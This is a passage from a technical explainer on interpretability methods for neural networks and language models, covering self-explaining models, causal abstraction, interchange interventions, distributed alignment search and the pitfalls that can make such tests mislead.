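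NLAs can still suggest what to investigate. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led Anthropic to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. But Karvonen and colleagues found that older Claude models could often guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone, both in this case and in three other NLA case studies. The right cause was among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

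### Models that explain themselves

If a reader's own knowledge can distort its descriptions, a model might be the best reader of its own activations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to explain Llama-3.1-8B. In one task, the explainer was given a direction from an SAE and described which inputs activate it. The table gives a language model's rating of how well these descriptions matched existing labels. It also shows how well descriptions of whole activations, which the explainers had not trained on, predicted where similar activations occur.

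| Explainer | SAE directions (out of 100) | Whole activations (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The target did much better on whole activations than the larger Llama-3.1-70B, so size does not explain its advantage. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same family, did about as well as the target. The 70B model also scored only 12.6 before the researchers trained a conversion between its activations and the target's. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from a similar internal format, which makes the activations easier to read. Li, Guo and colleagues also found an advantage for self-explanation when models predicted the results of changing activations or deleting parts of the input. Those tasks are better evidence about the target's processing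 because the correct answers come from interventions.

The evidence is mixed when models explain their behaviour without receiving activations as input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, and found that the original explanations were more useful for predicting what the model would do in other cases. This could happen without access to internal states, since a model with an unusual opinion may express it in an explanation and act on it elsewhere.

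Karvonen and colleagues controlled for this by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about how prompt edits change each model's behaviour. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as accurately as its own, so the experiment showed no sign that either had privileged information about itself. Barez and colleagues cite another negative result, in which models were no better at predicting their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, than at predicting other models' temperatures.

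## How to test whether a model uses an abstraction

A probe, a feature label or an English description can be accurate even if the network doesn't use what it describes. The strongest general test of use is *causal abstraction*, which *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned into a method for neural networks. Researchers write down a simple algorithm that might explain the network and match each of the algorithm's intermediate values to a part of the network. They then check whether changing a value in the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network.

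### Swapping an intermediate value

Suppose a network always adds three numbers correctly. We hypothesize that it computes (a + b) + c, and that one location in the network holds a + b. The test has four steps.

1. Run the network on a *base* input, such as (1, 3, 5). It returns 9.
2. Run it on a *source* input, such as (4, 5, 6). It returns 15. Save the activation at the chosen location.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the activation at that location with the saved one. This is an *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching.
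4. Make the same change in the algorithm. There, a + b goes from 4 to 9, so the answer becomes 9 + 5 = 14.

The network also returns 14 if the location holds a + b and the network uses it as the algorithm does, but it still returns 9 if its output doesn't depend on that location. Geiger and colleagues describe a network with three neurons that hold a + b, a + b + c, and c. Only the second affects the output, so swapping the first neuron's value has no effect, even though a probe can read a + b perfectly from that neuron.

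The choice of inputs matters. The inputs above come from Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, while the 2021 paper uses (1, 2, 3) as the base to illustrate the test.

| What the location supplies to the output | Base (1, 3, 5), source (4, 5, 6) | Base (1, 2, 3), source (4, 5, 6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a + b | 14 | 12 |
| a + c | 13 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 12 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 15 |
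| Nothing | 9 | 6 |

With a base input of (1, 2, 3) and a source input of (4, 5, 6), an answer of 12 fits three hypotheses, because each number in the source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base. Researchers therefore need to test many pairs of base and source inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory does not specify which interventions to test.

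*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer:

IIA = (number of swaps with matching answers) / (number of swaps tested)

With digits from 0 to 9, the addition task has 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. If the answers match for every pair, every change to a + b in the algorithm has an equivalent change in the network.

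A network can give the right answer for every input and still have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) below 100%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example with two true-or-false inputs and two intermediate variables. The network was correct on all four input combinations, but six of the 32 possible swaps gave the wrong result, for an IIA of 81.25%.

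Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another when both contain words such as "every" and "not". A BERT-based network was 88% accurate and partly matched an algorithm from formal logic, while an LSTM was 46% accurate and showed no such match.

Networks often spread one value over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns which directions in activation space to swap. Because DAS is trained to find swaps that produce the algorithm's answers, a good score may partly result from the search and not only from how the network computes.

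### Swaps that open a dormant pathway

A learned swap can produce the expected answer through a part of the network that does not normally affect the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that returns its input x. The network has three hidden values, (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2·h2 + h3. h1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, h2 could affect the output but is always 0, and h3 carries x to the output.

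With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, we now swap only the part of the activation along the direction (1, 1, 0). The base activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source activation is (5, 0, 5), so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped h3. But it is 5 only because the difference in h1 changed h2 to 2, a value that no input produces.

Deleting the direction does not reveal the problem. Removing it from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1) and reduces the output to 0, so the direction also looks necessary.

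Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, which had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention components in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later attention components use this signal to predict the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but had seemed to contribute little.

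The researchers used DAS to find one direction in that MLP and another in the *residual stream*, the running total of the layers' outputs. They then swapped activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, and how often it made the model predict the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

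| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

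The MLP turns 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect its output, which leaves room for such effects. Swapping the whole MLP activation did not weaken the preference, but swapping one direction inside it removed almost half of the preference. Most of that effect disappeared when the direction's disconnected part was removed. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as a faithful representation of the names' order.

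Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, would treat an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues prefer the log-odds because several components often contribute to the same signal, and a component that supplies half of it may never change the answer alone. That is a reasonable defence of the log-odds, but the contrast with the whole-MLP swap is better evidence that something is wrong with the direction.

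The reply also objects that removing the disconnected part can make a good direction look bad. In the small network, the good direction is h3, or (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But if we stretch the remainder to length 1, the output is 5, and the same is true for the remainder of the misleading direction (1, 1, 0). Without stretching, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the real direction's 1.8. So the check can't identify the real pathway in this network with either scaling.

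Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and say that such a network computes x in more than one way, as x − x + x. The arithmetic supports this description, since swapping along (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 4, swapping along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 4, and swapping h3 raises it by 4. Makelov and colleagues agree that the labels are arbitrary in the small network, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges the directions' roles, but they argue that a similar rotation in a real model would have to mix activations from different components.

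Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if researchers split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up, to first order, to the effect of swapping the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the answer in the opposite direction.

They therefore recommend comparing every learned swap with a swap of the whole activation, which requires no training. On the CausalGym benchmark, DAS scores are typically two to three times the whole-activation score. Most of this excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, training DAS to match the network's own effect instead of producing the largest possible one. Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction also exceeded the whole-activation result (140.7% compared with 123.6%). An excess should therefore not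 count as extra evidence for a direction, though it doesn't prove that the direction is wrong.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS rotates the activations before it swaps part of them, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require such a simple map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers allow any one-to-one map, they can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves it. The proof makes four other assumptions:

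- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Some activation in each layer leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.

In the addition network, suppose a map translates each activation into two labels, a supposed value of a + b and a serial number that identifies the input. After a swap from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 3, 5), the labels are 9 and the serial number of (1, 3, 5). No real input has this combination, so whoever builds the map can assign it to any spare activation that makes the network return 14. Doing the same for every other pair of inputs gives an IIA of 100%, even if the network never computes a + b, because the answers are built into the map.

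Maps like this can also be learned in practice. Sutter, Minder and colleagues used Pythia language models on a task like the one with Mary and John. The algorithm they tested had one intermediate value, the order in which the names appeared. With a flexible non-linear map, the IIA was 100% at every model size even when the weights were random and the models could not do the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at about step 3,000. A linear map came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained.

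One reply is to test the map on new inputs. IIA was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. The new inputs have to differ from the training data in a relevant way, because the high scores above also came from held-out examples.

Researchers can also restrict the maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that whether a system implements an algorithm always depends on which class of maps is permitted. It suggests choosing the class to suit the purpose of the explanation. For example, if the explanation mentions a representation of a + b, the network should contain and use information about a + b, and it should be possible for that representation to be wrong. The paper also reports that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores such a variable non-linearly, which makes linear maps a sensible starting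 point.

Even linear maps can mislead, though. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before. Another direction determines whether the next verb is singular (a negative value) or plural (a positive value). Suppose the gender and verb values are (−2, −1) for "the man next to the counter" and (2, −1) for "the woman next to the counter", so both sentences continue with "is". Replacing the first sentence's component along (1, 1) with the second's gives (0, 1), which changes the verb to "are". Gender appears to control the verb, although the model never uses it that way.

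Unlike h2 in the earlier network, the verb direction is active in ordinary sentences, so checking for dormant directions would not catch this. Running the model without intervening is easier and would catch it, because the model still writes "is" after "the woman next to the counter". A false rule that correctly predicted the model's answers without intervention would be harder to reject. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found that DAS learned such features, which they call *parasite features*, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

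### Several explanations that pass

Even with simple maps and no dormant pathways, more than one explanation can pass the same test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows that many can pass for a small network, and that they differ in which algorithm they say the network uses and where in the network it runs.

One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR in several ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers searched for explanations in two directions.

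- Starting from the network, they looked for *circuits*, subsets of neurons and connections that still gave the right answers when run alone. They found 85 perfect circuits. Each had an average of 535.8 interpretations that assigned a logical operation to every neuron and fitted its activations.
- Starting from the algorithm, they took two ways of building XOR and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate values with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

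Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches with perfect IIA from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four operations.

The circuit counts partly result from a lenient test. A circuit passes if its final answers are right, even if its neurons behave differently than in the full network. The matches with perfect IIA are more troubling because they passed interchange tests. But without noise, XOR has only four inputs, and therefore 16 ordered pairs, so a wrong explanation has far fewer chances to fail than it would on a language task.

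The problem does occur in larger models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible subsets grows so quickly with a model's size that some must add up to almost the same result. Small differences between them don't change the model's answer if it scores well above the alternatives.

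Some of these alternatives are compatible. Suppose two neurons both store x, and a network outputs "yes" if their sum is positive. Either neuron alone gives the right answer, so there are two perfect circuits. Both describe something the network does, so a complete explanation would include both. But two different ways of building XOR from the same neurons conflict, because an intermediate value means something different in each.

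Whether several explanations are acceptable depends on what they are for. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different quantities but make the same predictions. If the goal is only to predict or change an answer, any explanation that makes this possible may be enough. But disabling a dangerous behaviour requires knowing about every circuit that can produce it, because removing one may leave the others working.

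Choosing the simplest explanation did not solve the problem in these experiments because several explanations were equally sparse. The paper suggests also requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. This requirement would rule out an explanation that mentions only one of the two neurons.

### What each test can rule out

The tests in this table rule out different mistakes, and passing one is compatible with failing another.

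| Test | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give a reader the input but no activations | If it does as well, the score is not evidence about the model's internal states | The network may hold the information without using it |
| Repeat the analysis on a randomised network | If the score is as high, it is not evidence of anything learned | Later layers may ignore what the network learned |
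| Delete part of the network (*ablation*) | If the answers stay the same, the network can do without that part | The part may matter for a different reason from the one proposed |
| Swap in activations from another input | If the answer differs from the algorithm's, the proposed match is wrong | The swap may use a dormant pathway, a parasite feature or an overly flexible map |
| Try inputs unlike the original data | If the answers differ, the algorithm doesn't describe the network there | Two different methods may still give the same answers |

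Barez and colleagues describe ablation as a test of whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, and interchange as a test of whether it is sufficient. In the network with two copies of x, either neuron is sufficient, so neither is necessary.

The direction of a swap also affects which parts a test finds. In a chain where every part has to work, damaging the parts one at a time reveals all of them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that repairing them one at a time in a damaged run reveals only the last part.

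Several recent proposals add checks to the basic interchange test. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) recommends reporting how far a swap moves activations outside their normal range, and repeating the swap in different contexts. The first check would catch the small network's h2, which is always 0 until the swap sets it to 2. But an unusual activation can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tries to separate harmless cases from harmful ones, and points out that in real networks nobody knows which successful swaps worked for the right reason.

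Other proposals change how researchers report IIA. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, divide the inputs into those where an algorithm predicts the results of swaps well and those where it doesn't. An overall IIA of 80% could mean that the algorithm is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right for most inputs and fails for one recognisable kind. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, develops statistical guarantees that remain valid when researchers choose further tests based on earlier results. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis of circuits and found that the evidence no longer held after the changes.

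For the addition network, researchers could combine these checks by using some pairs of inputs to learn the location of a + b, then keeping that location fixed. They would test swaps at that location on numbers the search had not used, compare the results with those from swapping the whole layer, and check that the new activations stay within their normal range. They would also repeat the whole search on an untrained copy of the network. For the tests, they would choose pairs like (1, 3, 5) and (4, 5, 6), for which swapping a + b, a + c or b + c would give different answers.
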